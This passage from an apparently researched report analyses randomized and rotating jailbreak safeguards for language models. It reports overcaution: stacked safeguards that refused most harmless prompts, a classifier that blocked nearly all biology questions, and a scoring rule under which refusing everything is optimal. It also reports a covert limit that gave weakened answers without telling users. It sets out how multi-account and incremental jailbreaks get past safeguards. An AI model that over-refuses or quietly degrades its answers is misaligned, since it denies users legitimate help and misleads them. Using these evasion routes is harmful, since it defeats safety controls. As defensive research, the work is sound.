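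The models can also include attackers with different abilities, as *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2016) does. Suppose 70% of attackers know only attack 1 and 30% know only attack 2. Always using B then lets through 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25% of attacks, compared with 42% for the mixture. Mixing protects against attackers who can choose their method, but it can let through more attacks than a fixed choice when attackers know only one.

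### Fitting the models to data

Several models of ordinary software take their figures from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of known flaws from 0 to 10. These ratings are easy to obtain, but they don't measure how often an attack works against a particular configuration. Language model developers would have to measure these success rates themselves, separately for each kind of attack, since Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model did far better against one of their two automated attacks than against the other.

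*Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs* (2023) argues that in most cases it is unrealistic to assume the defender fully knows the attacker's rewards. It proposes algorithms that learn good switching strategies without this knowledge, using methods for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best slot machine by playing. On several datasets, these algorithms matched the best existing methods while using much less information. But they learn from the outcome of each attack, which is harder to observe for jailbreaks because a successful one may look like an ordinary conversation.

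Sengupta and colleagues describe a few models that use records of real attacks. One estimates the usual time between attacks and chooses the longest switching interval shorter than that. Another uses past behavior to update its estimate of how the attacker responds. In a separate experiment, researchers rotated a server's operating system every 60 to 300 seconds. Rotating every 60 seconds disrupted automated network scans. Rotating every 300 seconds worked less well against automated attacks but still worked well against human experts.

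Practical evidence is scarce. More than half of the projects in the survey used only simulated networks or applications, about 34% used realistic test systems, and about 13% had led to commercial products that deal with live attacks. Sengupta and colleagues attribute the slow adoption to the added cost and the harm to service quality.

### What a switch costs

The mixture in the example is easy to implement if both safeguards are always running and the developer only has to choose between them. But replacing an operating system or loading a different model takes time and can interrupt service. The 2016 web-application model therefore adds a switching cost K, which can depend on the old and new variants, and a weight α that sets how much this cost matters relative to security. A bank, for instance, should choose a low α.

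Suppose the developer redraws the safeguard once a day using the 5/11 mixture. The chance of a switch on any given day is

2 × 5/11 × 6/11 ≈ 0.5,

or one every two days. If K is measured in percentage points of attack success and α is 1, the mixture has a total cost of 42 + 0.5K, while always using B costs 60. Mixing is worthwhile only if K is below about 37 points. Using A a little less often isn't a sensible compromise either. In this example, every smaller share of A is worse than either the full mixture or B alone.

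The developer could instead save money by keeping each safeguard for longer. In *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense*, Li, Shen and Zheng (2020) choose the order of the variants and the timing of switches together, because the cost of a switch depends on which variant is in use and which comes next. For example, each day the developer might switch from A to B with probability 12%, and from B to A with probability 10%. A would still be in use 5/11 of the time, but the developer would switch about every nine days instead of every two.

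The slower schedule that produces this saving also makes the safeguard easier to predict. *Optimal Timing of Moving Target Defense* (2019) assumes, as a worst case, that the attacker always learns which variant was in use during the period just ended. Under the slower schedule, an attacker who expects yesterday's safeguard to be in use today will be right about nine times out of ten. By choosing the better attack each day, the attacker succeeds 63% of the time, so the developer would have been better off using B throughout. Under the original schedule, learning yesterday's draw would not have helped the attacker predict today's.

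A switch can also fail. In an example from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games* (2020), a cloud system abandons a switch if network traffic slows down too much, so the switches that slow traffic most are the most likely to fail. The old configuration then stays in place, which makes the system easier to predict. In *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, Anderson and Mitchell modeled the effectiveness of moving-target defenses in two ways and found settings that make the protected resource less secure than before.

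### FlipIt

Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) developed FlipIt, a game that models when to switch, at RSA Laboratories after intruders breached the security company RSA. Two players compete for control of a resource such as a server, password or secret key. Either can take control at any time by making a move, and each move has a cost. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player finds out who was in control only by moving. Each player's score is the share of time they spent in control minus the cost of their moves.

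In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals, each starting at a random moment. Suppose the defender moves every d days and the attacker every a days, with d no larger than a. The attacker moves during a fraction d/a of the defender's intervals, on average halfway through, and so controls the resource for d/(2a) of the time.

For example, suppose a move costs the defender the value of one day of control and costs the attacker the value of 1.5 days. At the equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing pace, the defender moves every three days and the attacker every 4.5. The attacker controls the resource a third of the time, but the cost of its moves cancels that gain. The defender controls it two thirds of the time and has a net score of one third after subtracting the cost of its moves.

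The defender can do better by committing to move slightly more often than once every three days. Each attacker move then gains less than 1.5 days of control on average, which is less than the move costs, so a rational attacker gives up. The defender's net score rises to nearly two thirds. This first-mover advantage depends on the attacker knowing the defender's pace and believing that it will continue. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that defenders should make their own moves as cheap as possible, for instance by running servers on virtual machines that are easy to replace with clean copies.

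A regular schedule works badly against an attacker who learns when the defender last moved. If the defender resets a server every Monday at nine, the attacker can break in at one minute past and keep control until the following Monday. Van Dijk and colleagues recommend random intervals. With exponentially distributed intervals, a reset is equally likely at any moment, however long ago the last one was, so knowing when the last reset happened no longer helps the attacker. In their experiments, waiting a fixed time after each move before starting the random wait worked even better.

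Jailbreaks differ from this game in two ways. The attacker quickly notices a change because the jailbreak stops working, and finding a new jailbreak takes time, unlike a FlipIt move. If finding one takes two days and the developer changes the safeguard every seven days, the attacker has a working jailbreak for five days out of seven, or 71% of the time. If the intervals between changes are exponentially distributed with an average of seven days, the share is e^(−2/7), or 75%. Random timing doesn't help here because the attacker doesn't need to guess when the safeguard changes.

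Changing safeguards more often helps a great deal. If the developer changes the safeguard every two days, the attacker never has a working jailbreak, but if the intervals are random and average two days, the attacker has one 37% of the time. These figures assume that each safeguard is new. If the developer rotates among the same few variants, attackers can keep a jailbreak for each and find the one that works in minutes.

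FlipIt also treats control of the resource as all or nothing. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds insiders to the game but keeps this rule, so neither game fits a jailbreak that unblocks only some requests. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) notes that FlipIt has only one target and that the two-stage leader-follower game doesn't capture attackers who persist in secret. *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (2025) has the defender keep an estimate of the system's condition. In equilibrium, the defender moves when the estimate crosses a threshold and otherwise avoids the overhead of moving.

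### What the attacker loses when the target changes

The value of a change depends on how much of the attacker's work it destroys. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011) divides attacks on randomized programs into five classes and compares a secret key drawn once with a key redrawn while the program runs.

| Class of attack | What the attacker does | Benefit of redrawing the key |
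|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | Uses nothing that the key changes | None |
| Deputy | Gets the program to apply the secret key to the attacker's own data | None |
| Brute force or entropy reduction | Guesses the key, or builds an exploit that works for many keys | At most doubles the expected time |
| Probing | Makes the program reveal the key, then attacks | Some, if the key changes very quickly |
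| Incremental | Learns the key piece by piece | Possibly large |

In their example of an incremental attack, the key has four bytes with 256 possible values each, and the attacker can tell when one byte is right. Guessing the bytes one at a time takes 514 probes on average and at most 4 × 256 = 1,024, while guessing all four at once would take about two billion on average. If the key changes partway through, the attacker has to start again from the first byte.

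The chance of finding all four bytes within m probes, for m up to 256, is the number of ways to choose four items from m, divided by 256⁴. For m = 100 this is 3,921,225 / 4,294,967,296, or about one in 1,100. If the key changes every 100 probes, the attacker needs about 1,100 rounds on average. The table gives the average effort for different rates of key change, with attack times that assume 300 tries a second, as before.

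| Key changes | Probes needed on average | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 514 | 2 seconds |
| Every 100 probes | 110,000 | 6 minutes |
| Every 50 probes | 930,000 | 52 minutes |
| Every 25 probes | 8.5 million | 8 hours |
| Every 4 probes | 17 billion | 1.8 years |

Evans and colleagues consider changing the key every 50 or 100 probes ineffective because the attack still succeeds quickly. More frequent changes would add too much overhead for most systems, but they cite an implementation that changed the keys for scrambled instructions every tenth of a second and slowed programs by 14% on average. At 300 probes a second, the key would change every 30 probes and the attack would take about four hours.

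The defender can also change the key in response to events, such as a crash or a suspicious message. Because an attacker may find a probe that doesn't trigger a change, Evans and colleagues suggest changing the key on a schedule as well. When a system has several protections, they also suggest staggering the changes, so that the attacker never has long to work before something changes.

A copied role-play jailbreak that uses abilities every variant of a language model needs is a circumvention attack, and changing the safeguard won't stop it. Switching can slow an incremental attack, in which the attacker gets past several layers one at a time. In the earlier example, one wording in 100 gets past each layer, and recognizable refusals let an attacker beat three layers in about 300 attempts. If the developer moved the account to fresh versions of all three layers after every 30 attempts, the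 attacker would have to beat all three within 30 attempts. The chance of that is about 0.3%, so the attack would take roughly 9,000 attempts. At a one-in-1,000 risk of exclusion per attempt, almost every attacker would be excluded first.

### Games about jailbreaks

Since 2025, several papers have modeled jailbreak defense as a game, and in most of them the defender chooses among replies rather than safeguards. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, treat a conversation as a tree of possible moves. In each round, the model accepts, rejects or redirects a request, and the attacker sees the reply before writing the next prompt. A jailbreak scores +1 for the attacker and −1 for the defender, and every other outcome scores 0. In their example, a model redirects a dangerous role-play request to a safer topic instead of refusing it,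 which lets the attacker succeed with a follow-up question.

The number of possible prompts is unlimited, so nobody can solve the whole game. Han and Zhu instead propose a "Purple Agent" that simulates an attacker's likely next prompts and blocks those that lead toward a jailbreak. It aims to keep the average success rate low for attacks similar to the current conversation, but an attacker who keeps trying nearby prompts can still succeed. The scoring also gives a blocked request the same value as a safe answer, so refusing every request would be an optimal strategy.

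Another approach trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) scores each reply from −1 to 1, with a plain refusal scoring 0. Because the defender can always refuse, its average score is at least 0 for any prompt once neither side can improve. The paper describes this as a guarantee of safe responses, but says that training may not reach that point.

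*MAGIC* (2026) argues that such a guarantee covers only the average. A model that gave a good answer scored 0.5 nine times out of ten and a dangerous answer scored −1 the other time would average 0.35 and satisfy the condition. *MAGIC* has the attacker move first and the defender respond, and claims that every reply is then safe at equilibrium. To rely on this, a developer would still have to train a model to that equilibrium and trust that the scores are accurate.

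Two other papers deal with imperfect judgment. *Safety Game* (2025) has the model draw its reply at random from several candidates, with probabilities that balance helpfulness against a fixed budget of extra risk. It treats the helpfulness and risk scores as noisy, so its guarantee holds only if their errors stay within a known limit. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) considers small safety filters, which can't learn to recognize every kind of attack. For each harmful purpose, the strongest attacker in its model uses only the combinations of techniques that work best against the filter.

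*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) studies attacks spread over a sequence of messages and allows for a defender who doesn't see or remember everything. It uses von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem to show that the game has a definite value, which each side can guarantee by choosing a complete plan at random. The defender may do worse by choosing randomly again at each step instead.

Suppose a dangerous procedure consists of two pieces of information, each with legitimate uses. The safeguard has no record of what it has already told a user, and the developer wants honest users to get each piece half the time. If the safeguard tosses a coin for every request, someone who asks for both pieces gets both a quarter of the time. If it instead tosses one coin per account to decide which piece that account may have, nobody gets both from one account. An attacker with two accounts still has an even chance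 of getting both, because the two coins come up differently half the time.

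## What variation costs users, testers and regulators

A developer that runs many variants has to maintain all of them, which includes handling their crash reports. When a program crashes on a customer's computer, it can send the developer the address of the instruction that failed and a snapshot of nearby memory. Larsen and colleagues describe how the developer's server then finds the line of source code that produced the instruction and groups the report with earlier ones, so that programmers can fix the most common faults first.

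Compiled variants break the lookup from crash address to source line because each variant puts the same line at a different address. If 500 customers hit one bug, the server receives 500 different addresses and may list them as 500 rare faults instead of one common one. The developer could store a lookup table for every variant, but at 200 megabytes per table, a million variants would need 200 terabytes. Alternatively, the developer could translate each report into what an undiversified copy would have sent, but would need a record of how each variant was built. ASLR causes much less trouble, since the server only has to subtract one offset for each memory region.

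An update often contains only the differences between the old file and the new one, so each variant needs its own update. The developer also has to keep enough finished variants in stock for downloads to start at once, and may throw away the leftovers at the next release. In 2014 Larsen and colleagues found that researchers had paid little attention to patches or crash reports. They also found that storing and reusing the results of repeated work can cut each variant's compile time by up to 92%.

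Diversification can also make updates safer. Attackers compare a program before and after an update to find the flaw it fixed, then attack people who haven't installed it. If the developer reshuffles the whole program with every release, the fix is harder to find among thousands of other changes.

Variation also makes it harder to verify that a program comes from its published source code. Normally, anyone can compile the source and compare the result with the distributed file, provided the build process gives the same output each time. If every copy differs, the comparison fails unless the developer supplies that copy's random seed. A user can safely receive the seed for their own copy. But an auditor checking everyone's copies needs all the seeds, and anyone with a seed can reconstruct the layout the developer wanted to hide.

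Safeguards that vary between copies of a language model are also hard to maintain. If a researcher reports a jailbreak that works on their account, the developer's staff may try it on a different variant and get a refusal. To tell whether the report is mistaken, the staff need to know which variant the researcher had.

Variation would also multiply repair work. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic narrowed a classifier that had blocked almost every biology question since the model's launch. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules for allowed and blocked content, consulted experts, prepared new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 then passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. With 100 variants, Anthropic could reuse the rules and expert advice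 but would have to retrain and check each classifier separately.

### Three hundred trials for each variant

A tester usually wants to show that attacks succeed less often than some acceptable rate. If the true rate is 1%, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

A tester who makes 300 attempts without a success can say, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 1%. In general, n failures in a row put the upper limit near 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

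The limit applies only to the variant that the tester attacked. Finding a separate limit for each of 100 variants, at 300 attempts each, takes 30,000 attempts. If an expert needs five minutes per attempt, one variant takes 25 hours and all 100 take 2,500, which is more than a year of full-time work. Software that made an attempt every ten seconds would finish in 83 hours, but would have to start again whenever the developer changed the variants. If all 100 changed weekly, the test would run for about half of every week.

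Even 30,000 attempts don't give 95% confidence that all 100 limits are correct. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so about five of them could be. Keeping the chance that any limit is wrong to 5% takes about 757 attempts per variant, or 75,700 in total.

Spreading the original 300 attempts at random across the variants takes much less testing, but it only limits the average attack success rate. If one variant let every attack through and the other 99 blocked everything, the average would be 1%. The chance that all 300 attempts miss the open variant is again 4.9%. Three attempts on each variant would certainly expose it, but a variant that lets through half of all attacks would still block all three one time in eight.

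A developer could instead test the method that generates the variants. If testers thoroughly examine 300 randomly generated variants and find no serious weakness, they can be 95% confident that the method produces a weak one less than 1% of the time. If each of a million accounts has its own variant, nearly 10,000 could still be weak. Testers can learn more about the untested variants when all the variants closely resemble one another, but a jailbreak is then more likely to transfer between them.

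All these figures assume that attempts are independent and resemble the attacks that matter. Three hundred rewordings of one idea may be worth little more than one attempt, and failed attempts, however many, can't rule out an attack nobody has thought of.

### Tests that don't repeat

A safeguard that makes a new random choice for each query has to be tested with repeated attempts, since a prompt that fails once may succeed on the next try. Lucas and colleagues argue that randomness can also make a weak defense look strong. An attack that uses a defense's internals should do better than one that sees only its answers. If it does worse, the defense has probably disrupted the attack's search without becoming safer. Randomness also weakens attacks that see only the answers, so evaluators can no longer rely on this comparison to spot a weak defense.

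Deterministic defenses allow a simpler check, which Lucas and colleagues demonstrate on image classifiers. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, too many to try every combination of changes. The researchers therefore choose between one and six directions in which to change the picture and test a grid of points along them. Nine steps along each of six directions give up to 531,441 points. They also run the usual search, which uses the classifier's internals, restricted to the same directions. If the grid finds damaging changes that the search misses, the defense may be hiding them from the search without removing them.

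They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a defense that other researchers had already broken. On an undefended classifier, one run of the internal search found 92% of the pictures that any method had shown to be vulnerable, and the grid found 98%. With the defense, one run of the search found 63% and the grid found 95%. Running the search 20 times raised its share to 91%, so a tester who ran it only once would have overrated the defense. If the defense had been randomized, detecting a 1% failure rate at each grid point would have taken about 300 tries per point, or up to 159 million in total.

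The check doesn't carry over directly to language models because nobody can lay a grid over all possible prompts. But developers can follow the researchers' advice to evaluate a fixed version of any randomized defense, for example by giving testers a setting that freezes the random draw. A safeguard that stays the same within each deployment is already fixed for a tester who uses only one account.

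A language model may answer the same prompt differently even when random sampling is turned off. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts with the models set to always choose the most likely next word, which should have reproduced the same answers, but 6.3% of the answers changed. Typically, the old and new answers matched for about 450 characters and then diverged at a point where two candidate words were almost equally likely. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on which other prompts the computer processes at the same time, decided between them.

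The language model that Alotaibi and Ahmed used to judge whether each answer was harmful was also inconsistent. When given the same material twice, it changed its verdict in 4.7% of cases. It also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers. Counting those as failed attacks would have understated the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards. Differences of a few points between two variants may therefore be noise, and testers need several runs of each to tell. On Llama-2, the first two runs seemed to confirm one of the Vicuna findings, but the apparent confirmation disappeared after a third run.

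### False refusals in assembled stacks

Developers could produce many variants with little effort by combining a few parts, like the 20 two-way checks in the tracing example. But they can't easily predict from the parts how often a combination will refuse honest users.

Alotaibi and Ahmed sent Vicuna 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. It refused 8% of them with no safeguards, and between 8% and 39% when each of seven safeguards was tested alone. Across those seven tests, 60% of the prompts were refused at least once. With all seven safeguards running together, 83% were refused, including 23 prompts that every safeguard had let through on its own.

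The extra refusals seem to come from the two layers that change what the model reads, the refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator. A model that might answer despite either change alone can refuse when it faces both. The layers' separate results predicted a 90% refusal rate on 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, which tests for excessive refusal, but the full stack refused 398 of them.

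These prompts are much more likely to cause refusals than most customers' requests, so refusal rates in ordinary use would be lower. But rates measured on ordinary requests can also mislead. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle-layer probe to block only 1% of a collection of general instructions, yet adding it to Vicuna raised refusals of the 100 harmless prompts from 8% to 26%.

Testing every combination of the 20 checks 300 times would take about 315 million trials. The developer would have to leave most combinations untested, and some customers might get a combination that refuses far more requests than the others.

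Diversity can add to false refusals. If the seven safeguards had refused harmless prompts independently, together they would have refused 81%. They refused 60% because their refusals often overlapped. Defenders want layers that catch different attacks, but such layers may also refuse different harmless requests.

### The same question, two answers

A hosted model might answer a pharmacist who asks which common medicines are dangerous together, but refuse a colleague who asks the same question from another account. Research on social media moderation gives some idea of how often equally good safeguards might produce such conflicting results.

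In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained language models to recognize toxic text and varied the random seed. The models were about equally accurate on average, but the decision on roughly 30% of the texts could change with the seed. The models sometimes disagreed even when human raters had been unanimous, so the disagreements weren't confined to hard cases. Disagreements were more common on texts about LGBTQ topics than on texts tagged as misogynistic or misandrist. The 30% figure may not apply to guard models, which judge dangerous requests rather than insults.

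Gomez and colleagues compare these decisions to a judge flipping a coin. They argue that arbitrary moderation can violate three principles in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with 173 parties: freedom of expression, non-discrimination and fair procedure. The treaty allows governments to restrict expression only where the law provides for it and the restriction is necessary, and a random seed cannot justify a restriction. The researchers acknowledge that the treaty mainly binds states, but they think laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act extend some of its principles to companies.

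A single safeguard can be just as arbitrary. If a platform's only model makes a mistake, it makes the same mistake for everyone, and users can't tell from its decisions that a model trained with another seed would have decided differently. With several variants deployed, users can compare results, and someone whom one variant wrongly refuses may get an answer from another. Gomez and colleagues cite a proposal to reduce disagreement by having the models vote, but if the same vote decides for every customer, the developer has gone back to a single safeguard.

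Developers already treat some customers differently, but they can give reasons for it. Anthropic offers verified life-science professionals safeguards that are more permissive for biology. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company is also starting to consider how far it trusts an account, to block fewer legitimate requests. Customers can challenge such a decision by showing that they are biologists, but they have no similar way to challenge a random assignment of safeguards, because nothing about them caused it. The developer can defend random assignment by arguing that it may protect everyone, but it has no reason to give a pharmacist whose request was refused when her colleague got an answer.

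Businesses would have a more practical complaint. If a company tests its product's prompts on one variant of a model and the live service uses another, some prompts that worked in testing will fail. The objection to unequal treatment is weakest where variants differ only on inputs that honest users rarely send, such as gibberish suffixes and ciphers.

### Reactions to hidden changes

Customers have objected strongly when developers changed how a model treated them without telling them at the time, as Anthropic did with a hidden limit on Fable 5's help with AI development. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic had disclosed the limit in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Within hours of the release, researchers protested that Fable 5 could give them a deliberately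 weakened answer without their knowing. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Anthropic soon apologized and said it would make the safeguard visible to users.

Anthropic had published the policy and hidden only whether it applied to a particular answer, but that was what the critics objected to. Publishing a design may therefore not satisfy users if decisions about their own requests stay secret. Some of the anger was also about competition, because Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research.

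In September 2025 OpenAI started testing a system that sometimes moved a ChatGPT conversation to another model when the conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system decided message by message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had first described the system as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", a much narrower purpose. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, paying customers could not turn the system off, and one complained of "silent overrides".

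Neither company assigned safeguards at random, and both cases involved secrecy as well as unequal treatment. They don't show how customers would react if a developer announced random assignment in advance and was always open about refusals.

### What evaluators and regulators need to know

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them, and to give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of the most capable models must also carry out adversarial testing, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and officials must protect trade secrets.

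These duties don't specifically mention safeguards that vary between customers. To judge such a scheme, a regulator or outside evaluator would need to know how many variants exist, how the developer assigns them and how strong the weakest one is. After an incident, investigators would also need to know which variant the user had, so the developer would have to log the variant with each request and keep old variants. Keeping them would take little storage if they were as small as Du and colleagues'.

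The developer can follow Kerckhoffs's principle and publish most of this without revealing anyone's variant. It can also publish test results for the average and the weakest variant, although a large gap between them would encourage attackers to open more accounts in search of a weak one.

Outsiders can't judge how good the protection is from the training method alone, because nobody can calculate how a safeguard will behave from a description of its training. Somebody has to test the variants themselves. With a well-tested cipher, by contrast, anyone who knows that the key is random and 128 bits long can calculate how long guessing it would take.

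Developers could allow some checks of a variant after retiring it. When the variant enters service, the developer publishes a hash of its files, which reveals nothing useful about them. After retiring the variant, the developer gives the files to an auditor, who recomputes the hash to confirm that they haven't changed. The developer should hand over the files only if the variants still in service don't share the retired one's weaknesses.

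Confidential access for evaluators would resolve much of the remaining conflict. Under a suitable agreement, the developer could give them every variant and let them fix the random draws. They could then reproduce their results, attack the weakest variant directly, and ask all 100 variants the same harmless questions to see how often the answers differ.

Giving evaluators access to the variants wouldn't reduce the 30,000 trials, and each evaluator could leak them. If five organizations each gave ten people all 100 variants, an attacker would have 50 more people to target, and one theft would expose every customer's safeguard. Giving each organization a different 20 variants would limit the damage, but then no outsider could compare all 100. Independent researchers without an agreement would still see only the variants on their own accounts.

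Confidential access also doesn't help the refused pharmacist, who can't see the evaluators' results for her question. The developer could let customers appeal a refusal, then run the question through several variants and allow it if most of them would. But an attacker could appeal too, and would learn how the other variants respond without opening accounts on them. The developer would therefore have to limit the number of appeals, or accept them only from customers whose identity it had checked.
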